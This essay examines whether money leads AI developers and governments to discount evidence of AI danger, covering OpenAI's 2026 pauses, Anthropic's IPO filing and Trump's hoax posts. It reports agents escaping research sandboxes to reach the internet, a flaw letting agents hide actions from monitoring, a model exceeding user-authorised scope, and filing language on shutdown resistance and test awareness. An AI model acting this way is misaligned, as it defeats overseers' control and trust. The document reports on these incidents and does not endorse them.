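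On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026), OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can find and exploit serious unknown software flaws by itself, or attack highly secure targets without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited the attack and the Astra results as signs of growing risk and said the company had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

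Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Company and time | What it stopped or delayed | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Sales of existing models, and Astra training that met the new rules |
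| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Sales of Claude |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Sales to customers |
| OpenAI, late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Meta, by mid-September | The release of a Muse model | Its advertising business |

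OpenAI's August pause involved rebuilding its research systems, which took a lot of engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A new system for watching the models adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors, and that expense continues after the pause ends.

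OpenAI also stopped without waiting for anyone else. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outstripping progress on safety. He wanted the whole industry to agree on standards but did not make the pause depend on that. A company that cared only about its valuation or its lead over Anthropic might have kept going.

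We would expect even a selfish company to pause in OpenAI's circumstances. On purely financial grounds, a company should act if the chance of harm is above C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the company's own loss from the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week pause costs $1 billion and another attack would cost OpenAI $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The pause is worth it if the chance of another attack is above 20 per cent. OpenAI's agents had just attacked one company, and it was finding more escapes, so the chance must have looked high. The victims also knew whom to blame, which made lawsuits more likely.

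The pauses are evidence against the crude version of the claim, that money makes companies ignore every danger. They are weaker evidence about how companies treat a danger that is unlikely, hard to trace or years away, because the C/L threshold is much harder to meet in those cases.

### How much did the September pause prove?

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached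 the live internet.

OpenAI fixed what it found, resumed training on 1 October and gave an account of the restart on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety, said that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

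The company was therefore willing to stop, but it decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Eleven days may have been long enough, but losing money every day would have given the company a reason to think so, and nobody outside had the evidence to dispute its decision.

OpenAI kept selling models during the pause. It later said it had resumed training and "internal inference", which suggests that customers could use its products throughout. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), an article on the small French site Le Recul, says that OpenAI put a new model with a critical cyber rating online four days after announcing the pause. That claim needs confirmation from a second source. If it is right, OpenAI kept adding to the models it sold while it considered its newest systems too risky to train.

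OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, even though each notice could help someone sue. Financial self-interest explains this less easily than the rest of OpenAI's conduct. Some of these organisations might have discovered the activity anyway, and the law may have required OpenAI to warn some of them, but a company determined to admit as little as possible would probably have sent fewer notices.

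We know about these cases because somebody disclosed them. If another developer found that its agents had escaped, fixed the fault and told no one, the incident would not appear in the table. The record of public pauses may therefore make companies look more willing to admit danger than they are.

### The shelved model and the postponed listing

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope that users had authorised. An agent with this fault might, for example, change files that nobody had asked it to touch. This is a safety problem, but it would also annoy customers, so a software company with no interest in AI risk might have delayed the release too.

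The delay may also have cost OpenAI little, since GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old. By late October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz already expected a version 6.2. If it arrives soon, OpenAI will have lost some weeks of sales from an improved model, plus whatever it spent on the abandoned one.

Sam Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's public share sale looks expensive, because the company depends on investors to fund its plans. He told Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and Business Today reports that he cited safety concerns as the reason. Public shareholders would have pressed for growth while OpenAI was trying to slow part of its work.

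But rumours that OpenAI would delay its listing had reached the market in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, when its shares were reportedly less popular than Anthropic's. If OpenAI could only have sold shares at a disappointing price, waiting would have saved it money. A listing would also have forced it to describe its escaped agents in a prospectus, with legal liability for what it left out. Safety may have been the real reason for the delay, but it was also the possible reason that reflected best on OpenAI.

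The same problem affects Meta's delay of a Muse model. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, mentioned the delay in September while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He may have meant it as proof that companies could be trusted to hold back dangerous models on their own. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could afford to wait. Without the test results, we can't tell whether the model was dangerous, unfinished, or both.

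### Astra goes on sale with some functions restricted

OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might be rated critical. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, making Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions.

This is in one sense the clearest admission in the record. OpenAI gave a named product the highest danger rating in its own system just before selling it, and gave up some of what it could have sold to customers. But the rating arguably changed very little, because the model went on sale within four weeks of the first warning.

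When OpenAI announced preliminary results in August, before testing was complete, Altman wrote that the company was working to make Astra generally available because he did not think it was a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". But OpenAI eventually limited the most dangerous functions to a select group. The evidence seems to have affected how OpenAI released Astra, but not its decision to release it.

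That could be a sensible response if nearly all the danger comes from the cyber functions and the restrictions work, because the public can then have the benefits of the model without much of the risk. Admitting the danger also costs OpenAI little, since it loses only the customers who wanted those functions. But OpenAI has a strong incentive to believe that the restrictions work, because if they don't, the only safe alternative is to withdraw the whole model. A critical rating is also evidence of how capable Astra is, so we can't assume that it put buyers off.

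### What did Anthropic tell its investors?

In *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026), Semafor's business writers wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would turn "we might cause the end of civilization" into a risk factor. The lawyers mostly did so by reporting that people outside the company, and some inside it, were worried about this.

The wording below from Anthropic's IPO filing is taken from press coverage. Wang and Soni (2026) read a September draft for *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Boston 25 News, Nolan, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* used the version published in October.

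| Anthropic's words | Which systems | What Anthropic concedes |
|---|---|---|
| "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Advanced AI in general, especially if people misuse it or give it a lot of autonomy | People inside and outside the company have raised the concern |
| "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to "resist shutdown" | Mainly future models | A model might act against the people in charge of it |
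| "Potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" | Models that Anthropic tests | A model may behave differently when it notices a test, so the test can miss dangers |
| Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Present and future models | Models have become better at hiding their aims |
| "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" | Models on sale | Anthropic may discover a dangerous ability only after release |

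Anthropic claimed very little in the famous phrase in the first row. It wrote that concerns about such risks had come from "both within our organization" and outside it, which is true whether or not the concerns are justified. Elsewhere it said in its own voice that sufficiently advanced systems "could pose" these risks. But "could" fits a chance of one in ten as well as one in a billion, so an investor could not have inferred from it the estimates that people at Anthropic have given. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimated a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

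The less famous passages about testing are more damaging. If models can recognise a test, a good result is weaker evidence that Claude is safe, and Anthropic relies on such results when it decides what to release. A bank deciding whether to give Claude access to its systems has more reason to worry about this than about extinction. Anthropic did not limit the admission to a particular model, so the admission covers models that customers may already be using.

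The prospectus also leaves out some harms to other people. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills. A prospectus exists to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so this isn't evidence of deceit, but it means that even a serious harm can be left out if nobody can make Anthropic pay for it.

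### Mowshowitz's charge and Amodei's vow

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger "quite a lot" in its prospectus to sound like a normal company. He objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats keeping AI under human control as a routine business matter. The passages above mostly support his criticism of the wording, though the warning about tests is franker than his summary suggests.

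He also thinks that Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The draft filing gives investors reasons to expect limits on that willingness. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. It also said that the returns on safety spending were unclear and that new models drove its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Wang and Soni add that, in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

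Amodei sounded quite different on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted by Hindustan Times. He argued that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

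The two statements may mean that Anthropic was more cautious than it wanted investors to know, and that Amodei could say so once they had paid. Mowshowitz's second complaint points to this reading. Alternatively, the prospectus, over which Anthropic could be sued, may have described its real plans, while the vow was a speech for the occasion. Under both readings, the company told investors something more reassuring before the sale than after it.

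The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic could refuse to slow down alone, which is how Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, and still delay a particular model it didn't trust. But Amodei didn't say how confident the company has to be or how it would measure that confidence. Anthropic has told investors that its tests may miss dangers, so it isn't clear where the confidence would come from. The old pledge to pause was at least tied to the results of particular tests.

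Amodei also risked little by making the vow that day. Anthropic had just raised enough money to survive a short pause, and no safety finding was forcing it to choose between a model and its principles. The founders' control of the votes makes it easier for Amodei to keep his word. The Pentagon dispute suggests that he can accept a loss, but the February policy change suggests that he may not accept one that would help a competitor.

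Competitors have little reason to trust the vow either. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, OpenAI's Altman questioned whether either company fully understood the other's safety practices and warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. If OpenAI doesn't know how careful Anthropic is being, Anthropic's restraint won't persuade it to slow down.

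### Is talk of danger good advertising?

Some critics think developers benefit from talking about catastrophe. If they are right, we can't treat a company's warning as an admission against its own interests. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether developers benefit in this way among the basic questions on which people who study AI disagree.

A company might gain from warning about danger in several ways. Danger makes the product sound powerful, and Boston 25 News described AI's combination of enormous risk and potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Warnings can also make one company stand out as the responsible choice. The State of AI notes that this reputation attracted Coxon to Anthropic, although he then quit and warned the public about the whole industry. The investment analyst Gil Luria told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI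 and Anthropic were now large enough to encourage regulation, shape it and use it to prevent competition.

Luria's explanation doesn't fit all of Amodei's proposals. In September, Anthropic committed to independent monitors before any rule required them, and that commitment would not keep a new competitor out of the market. Amodei also wants a compulsory limit on the whole industry, which could keep new competitors out.

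Anthropic's share sale offers a rough test of whether warnings of danger put investors off. The company first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. After publishing its warning about humanity, it sold 980 million at $83, and orders exceeded the shares available, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The sale raised about a third more than the original plan would have at the middle of its price range.

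This doesn't show that the warning increased demand. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier, which is reason enough to want the shares. Amodei's views were also already well known, so investors learned little from the warning. SpaceX, which set the previous record for a share sale in June, gave far less space to risk factors. Investors were evidently willing to buy shares in a famous technology company with or without a warning about extinction.

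Investors might also believe the warning and still pay full price. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. If an investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this, the danger reduces the expected value of everything she could own by a tenth, so she can't protect herself by buying shares in a supermarket instead. A warning about extinction may therefore lower a company's share price less than any other serious warning would.

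A smaller disaster would leave survivors who could sue. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. Chakravorti points out that the company also told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a Claude model helps someone attack a power grid, the victims' lawyers could quote Amodei to show that he knew it might happen. General talk of danger therefore creates some legal risk, even if investors mostly ignore it.

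An admission about a product on sale would cost an AI company much more than a warning that AI could end the world, because a warning about all AI gives customers no reason to change supplier. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending "at any time and for any reason", according to the prospectus as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue. If Anthropic told them that the Claude model in their offices sometimes hid its actions, they could move to OpenAI the same day.

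## Do governments that depend on AI investment discount evidence of danger?

Some politicians discount evidence of danger, but it is hard to show that investment is the reason. In September 2026, President Trump called the danger of AI a hoax in a series of posts that also praised data centres for driving growth. But Texas and New York, which also had a lot of investment to lose, had stopped issuing permits for large data centres that summer. South Korea has a law on the safety of powerful models, though it depends more on AI chips than the United States does.

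### How much American growth comes from AI?

According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to American growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, which is about a third of the total. The estimate comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, who explained their method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026).

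Estimates for 2025 were much further apart. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the whole year, Gizmodo reported.

Imports explain much of the gap. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, not what it buys. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, and $6 billion of that pays for chips and servers made in Asia. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $4 billion. Tom's Hardware cited a report that computing components account for as much as three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and that most of this money is spent overseas. The same article cites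 the analyst Joseph Politano's estimate that AI investment contributed only 0.2 percentage points of 2025's 2.2 per cent growth.

Economists also disagree about which spending to count. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, counted software, computers and research that weren't all for AI, and Rubinton later told ColoradoBiz that their figure was probably the maximum. Knightley (2026), writing for the bank ING in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, tried several definitions of AI spending, the broadest of which includes photocopiers and medical instruments.

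| Period | Estimate by | Share of American growth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | 92% | All information-processing equipment and software, without subtracting imports |
| First nine months of 2025 | Rubinton and Patro | 39% | Business spending related to AI, broadly defined |
| All of 2025 | Politano | About 9% | AI investment minus imports |
| All of 2025 | Hatzius | Roughly zero | AI investment minus imports |
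| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | About 35% | Software, data centres, power and computers, minus net imports |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Knightley, broadest measure | 50% | All information-processing equipment, software and data centres |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Knightley, preferred measure | 36% | Computers, software and data centres, minus net imports |

The share can also change quickly. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI contributed only 0.14 points in the last quarter of 2025 because companies imported so much equipment. It would have contributed 0.75 points without the imports.

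If companies stopped building data centres, the United States would lose less than a third of its growth, because some of the workers, electricity and money would go to other projects. Knightley thinks the rush into technology displaced other business investment, which was lower than a year earlier in each of the six quarters to March 2026. But shifting those resources would take time, and a president facing an election might not be able to wait.

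The Trump administration has protected the AI boom by shielding many AI components from its broad tariffs, Axios reports, even though tariffs are among its favourite policies. Imports of AI-related products have grown 73 per cent since 2023, compared with 3 per cent for everything else, according to Fortune (2026).

### Savings, taxes and public shares

Households also spend more when their shares rise in value. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and mid-2026, American households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion. Knightley assumes they spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which adds spending worth about 0.44 per cent of GDP. The estimate probably overstates AI's effect, because it attributes the whole $33 trillion increase to AI.

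A small fall in share prices could undo some of this. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, and that a 7 per cent drop in the S&P 500 in the second half of the year would be enough to stop it. That loss would be large relative to recent growth, which was only 1.5 per cent in the second quarter, according to Business Report's *US GDP growth slows to 1.5% in second quarter* (2026).

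Governments collect tax on these gains. California is especially exposed because it relies heavily on income tax from rich residents, many of whom receive shares as pay. Its Legislative Analyst's Office has linked recent growth in income tax revenue to enthusiasm for AI shares. Federal tax rules reduce the national government's initial gain by letting companies deduct the full cost of new servers from their taxable profits in the year they start using them. The federal government also acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, giving it a direct stake in the industry.

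### The countries that sell the chips

Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, describe the boom as a powerful boost to American imports of high-technology equipment. A slowdown could therefore hurt the countries that export this equipment more than it hurts the United States.

In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the memory that AI servers need in large quantities. Chips made up about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025, and the National Pension Service is one of the largest shareholders in both companies. Even so, South Korea hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2024, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and manage their risks. The law costs the country very little, because the maximum fine is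 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the duties fall on model developers rather than memory chip makers.

A Taiwanese government fund owns about 6 per cent of TSMC, and exports of AI hardware helped Taiwan's economy grow by more than 7 per cent in 2025. Many Taiwanese also believe that other countries' need for their chips makes a Chinese invasion less likely. If the government resisted a slowdown in AI development, we couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting its income or trying to deter an invasion.

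Japan is exposed mainly through its investments. Its public pension fund holds American technology shares, SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, and the government has put money into Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make advanced chips. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties.

The Gulf states have invested in AI partly to prepare for a future without oil. The United Arab Emirates launched MGX, a $100 billion investment vehicle for AI, and Saudi Arabia moved resources to AI infrastructure from NEOM, its planned $500 billion city, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). If AI investments failed, these states would lose the industry that was supposed to replace oil. They already know that data centres can be attacked, because Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.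 A government can take that threat very seriously, and pay for better air defences, without accepting that AI models are themselves dangerous.

### What did Trump say in September 2026?

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". The day before, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

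His posts gave several reasons for carrying on. He called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that American law already banned companies from creating dangerous technologies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

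The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a narrower reading of Trump's post. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Johnson said the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. Someone could reject that forecast and still worry about AI agents breaking into banks. But Trump's post also dismissed "all other things bad", which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's reading.

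On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It was a small step against a danger Trump had called a hoax two weeks earlier. It put almost no burden on the industry, and it gave the companies and the White House an argument against a binding law.

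### Money, China or ideology?

Trump has a personal financial interest in AI. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 disclosures list millions of dollars in share purchases in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other technology companies. But it also estimates his wealth at $6.5 billion, so a few million dollars of shares seem unlikely to have changed his mind. He had more to lose politically if growth slowed just before the midterm elections.

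But other American politicians with the same national economy to worry about reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centres. Exposure to AI investment can't by itself explain why they disagreed with Trump.

Rivalry with China could make a president refuse to slow down alone even if he believed every warning, so it doesn't explain why he would call the danger a hoax. Trump cited President Xi Jinping's opposition to restricting AI. But NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* pointed out that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, had warned that weekend of AI's threat to national security. Someone who mainly feared losing to China might have seen that warning as an opening for a deal.

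Ideology best explains why Trump called the warnings a "hoax". He said they were even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam", and he grouped them with the investigation into Russian interference and his two impeachments. He had been calling global warming a hoax for more than a decade, starting long before AI investment mattered to the economy. He blamed the warnings on the "Radical Left", although those who had just called for a slowdown included Elon Musk and the heads of the two leading AI companies.

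Money may still have had an indirect influence. Oil companies spent years encouraging doubt about climate science, and a politician who learned to distrust one set of scientific warnings may find it easier to distrust another. Ideology and interests can also both play a part. Trump may have called the danger a hoax because he believes it is one, and opposed regulation because he wants growth and a lead over China.

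Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". We usually find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, but Trump took that as a sign that something was wrong with the warning.

### The states that stopped building

Texas suggests that governments that depend on AI investment do not always protect it. In 2025, its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the campaign group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out, and that the state then shut down its automatic system.

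New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centres. By then, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned them, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Trump replied that communities refusing data centres would end up "backwards and poor".

On 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans. All three states are hubs for data-centre construction, and the winners had campaigned on hard-line positions on it (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium and called his pause one "in name only". Voters also favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

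Data centres may not have decided the election. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and his economy. An earlier poll by The New York Times and Siena University partly supports him. It found that most voters cared more about other issues, and that 42 per cent trusted Republicans more on data centres while 40 per cent trusted Democrats more, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

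Politicians weigh votes as well as growth, so their incentives change even if the Republicans lose only a few close races over data centres. The benefits of a data centre go mostly to shareholders across the country, while people in one district live with the noise and the electricity bills. Abbott changed his position when defending the investment threatened his job.

### Were voters afraid of AI?

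Americans' objections to local data centres are mostly about the buildings themselves. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views on local data centres in their own words. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 28 per cent mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15 per cent land use and local disruption, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. Jesse Rhodes, one of the poll's directors, warned against treating opposition to data centres as a stand-in for fear of AI.

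Two surveys reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) support him. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and summer, but the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade stayed at 39 per cent. If growing fear of AI had caused the new opposition, that share should have risen too. People who used AI often were more optimistic about it than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres just as much.

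Over the same months, the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 per cent in January to 50 per cent in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). The share who thought data centres were bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 per cent.

In Jacobson's *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years*, however, Joseph Lopez, a Republican strategist in Texas, says data centres became a flashpoint because they are a local, concrete form of a broader anxiety about AI. People may not mention that anxiety when a pollster asks about a data centre. The surveys also ended before the September warnings, so fear of AI may have played a larger part by November.

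A moratorium on data centres could slow AI development whatever voters' reasons for supporting it. But a state can pause construction to protect its water supply without accepting that AI is dangerous. If the companies found a clean source of power and paid for everyone's electricity, the state might let them build again without asking whether the models are safe.

### Laws about the models themselves

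California shows better how a government that depends on AI investment treats evidence of danger, because it has considered two laws about powerful models. The first, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe, and would have let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

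In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also gave a reason unrelated to money: the bill regulated models by size and cost, so it could miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous. We would expect the two decisions from a government that accepts the danger but avoids the most expensive response to it, though they are also consistent with Newsom thinking the first bill was badly written.

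New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Financial exposure evidently doesn't prevent states from legislating on the danger. So far, though, these laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and neither state has ordered a company to withdraw a model.

### What oil exporters did with the science

In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, published a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Governments had asked for the report, and their delegates had approved its summary line by line. At UN talks in Poland that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, all major oil producers, would agree only to "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion".

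The argument over the verb "welcome" makes sense if we distinguish believing that a danger exists from admitting it. All four governments had allowed the scientific summary to be approved. They later objected to welcoming the report at a conference on emissions because doing so would have strengthened the case for faster cuts.

Norway depends heavily on oil and gas too, but it accepts the IPCC's findings. It has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991, and most new cars sold there are electric. It also keeps looking for more oil, which it can do because it exports nearly all the oil and gas it produces, and under UN rules the emissions count against the country that burns the fuel. Admitting the danger therefore doesn't require Norway to close its oil fields.

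Oil alone doesn't explain the US government's position on climate science. Its government accepted climate science under Barack Obama, disputed it under Trump and accepted it again under Joe Biden, while oil production rose to record levels. The change of party affected what the government said more than the value of the oil did. That makes ideology a more plausible explanation for Trump's posts about AI as well.

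Norway's example also suggests that a government can protect an investment without denying its danger. A country that depends on AI could fund safety research, endorse every scientific report and sign international declarations, while refusing any limit on the chips it sells. South Korea's small fines are closer to this approach than Trump's posts are. We could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much money influences governments if we judge by what they say about the danger.

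AI exporters might find Norway's position harder to maintain. Norway has put its oil income into a fund that owns shares around the world, so it would still be rich if the oil stopped selling. Taiwan has much less to fall back on if the world stops buying advanced chips. Norway's fund is also a large shareholder in Nvidia and Microsoft, so the country has a lot of money in AI even though it has no leading AI developer.

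### Why officials talk more easily about a crash

Financial authorities have said publicly that AI investment could end badly. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that AI companies' shares looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. In May 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, warned about private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. Data-centre builders increasingly rely on these loans.

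In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, gave the US Senate Banking Committee a similar warning about technology companies' off-balance-sheet borrowing and about AI companies that invest in and buy from one another. She said that if OpenAI earned less than it expected, several of its suppliers could get into trouble together. Some investors were buying insurance against default, as others had done before the 2008 housing crisis. She urged Congress to supervise these deals and to prevent a bailout of the industry, though she thought one had arguably begun.

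A central bank can discuss a crash more easily than the risk that an AI model might escape its developer's control, because financial stability is part of its job. It has data on debts and share prices, past crises to compare them with, and tools such as stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a large loss. No central bank has a similar duty to judge whether a model might escape. The evidence on that is newer and experts disagree about it, so an official who raised it would be speaking outside her expertise.

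Soto and colleagues illustrate how much people's jobs affect how they use the same evidence. They track the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, using measurements from METR. Safety researchers watch these measurements because an agent that can work alone for longer may also be harder to control. The Federal Reserve's economists use them to judge when AI might raise productivity.

Money could also explain some of the difference. A warning about a crash helps investors protect themselves, while a warning about dangerous models might lead to limits on what they own. But a central bank's warning about a crash can itself lower share prices and reduce growth, and central banks issued warnings anyway. Officials with secure jobs and a clear duty to speak seem able to say unwelcome things about an industry their country depends on.

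Politicians haven't ignored the danger of AI systems either. The UN Security Council scheduled a meeting on AI for September 2026, and the UN's human rights chief called for urgent action. But while a finance ministry automatically receives forecasts of growth and debt every few months, no office has to report regularly on how likely an AI disaster is.

### Would fear of a crash prevent a safety order?

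Governments that depend on AI investment could discount evidence of danger. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the next generation of models will cause a disaster, and that ordering a pause would certainly cause a recession. People would know when the recession began, what it cost and who caused it, but if the pause worked, nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. A government that accepted the 2 per cent estimate might still wait for stronger evidence, much as governments announce a tax on existing power plants and then don't impose it.

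The economic harm from a government order restricting AI depends heavily on how much the order covers. Withdrawing one developer's model would barely affect national growth, but a general halt to training might lower share prices enough to reduce household spending. Governments can therefore reasonably cite fear of a crash when they oppose a sudden halt to the whole industry, but it is a poor reason to leave a particular dangerous model on sale.

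The S&P 500 barely moved in September after the call for a slowdown, which is somewhat reassuring. But many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen, so a binding order could do more damage. The Federal Reserve would normally soften a slump by cutting interest rates, but it had just raised them, and cutting them could have made inflation worse.

Worry about a crash can also be a reason to act early. If regulators limited borrowing for data centres now, less debt would depend on the next model reaching the market, and a later safety order would do less harm. Myers West asked for closer supervision for economic reasons, but that supervision could also have this effect.

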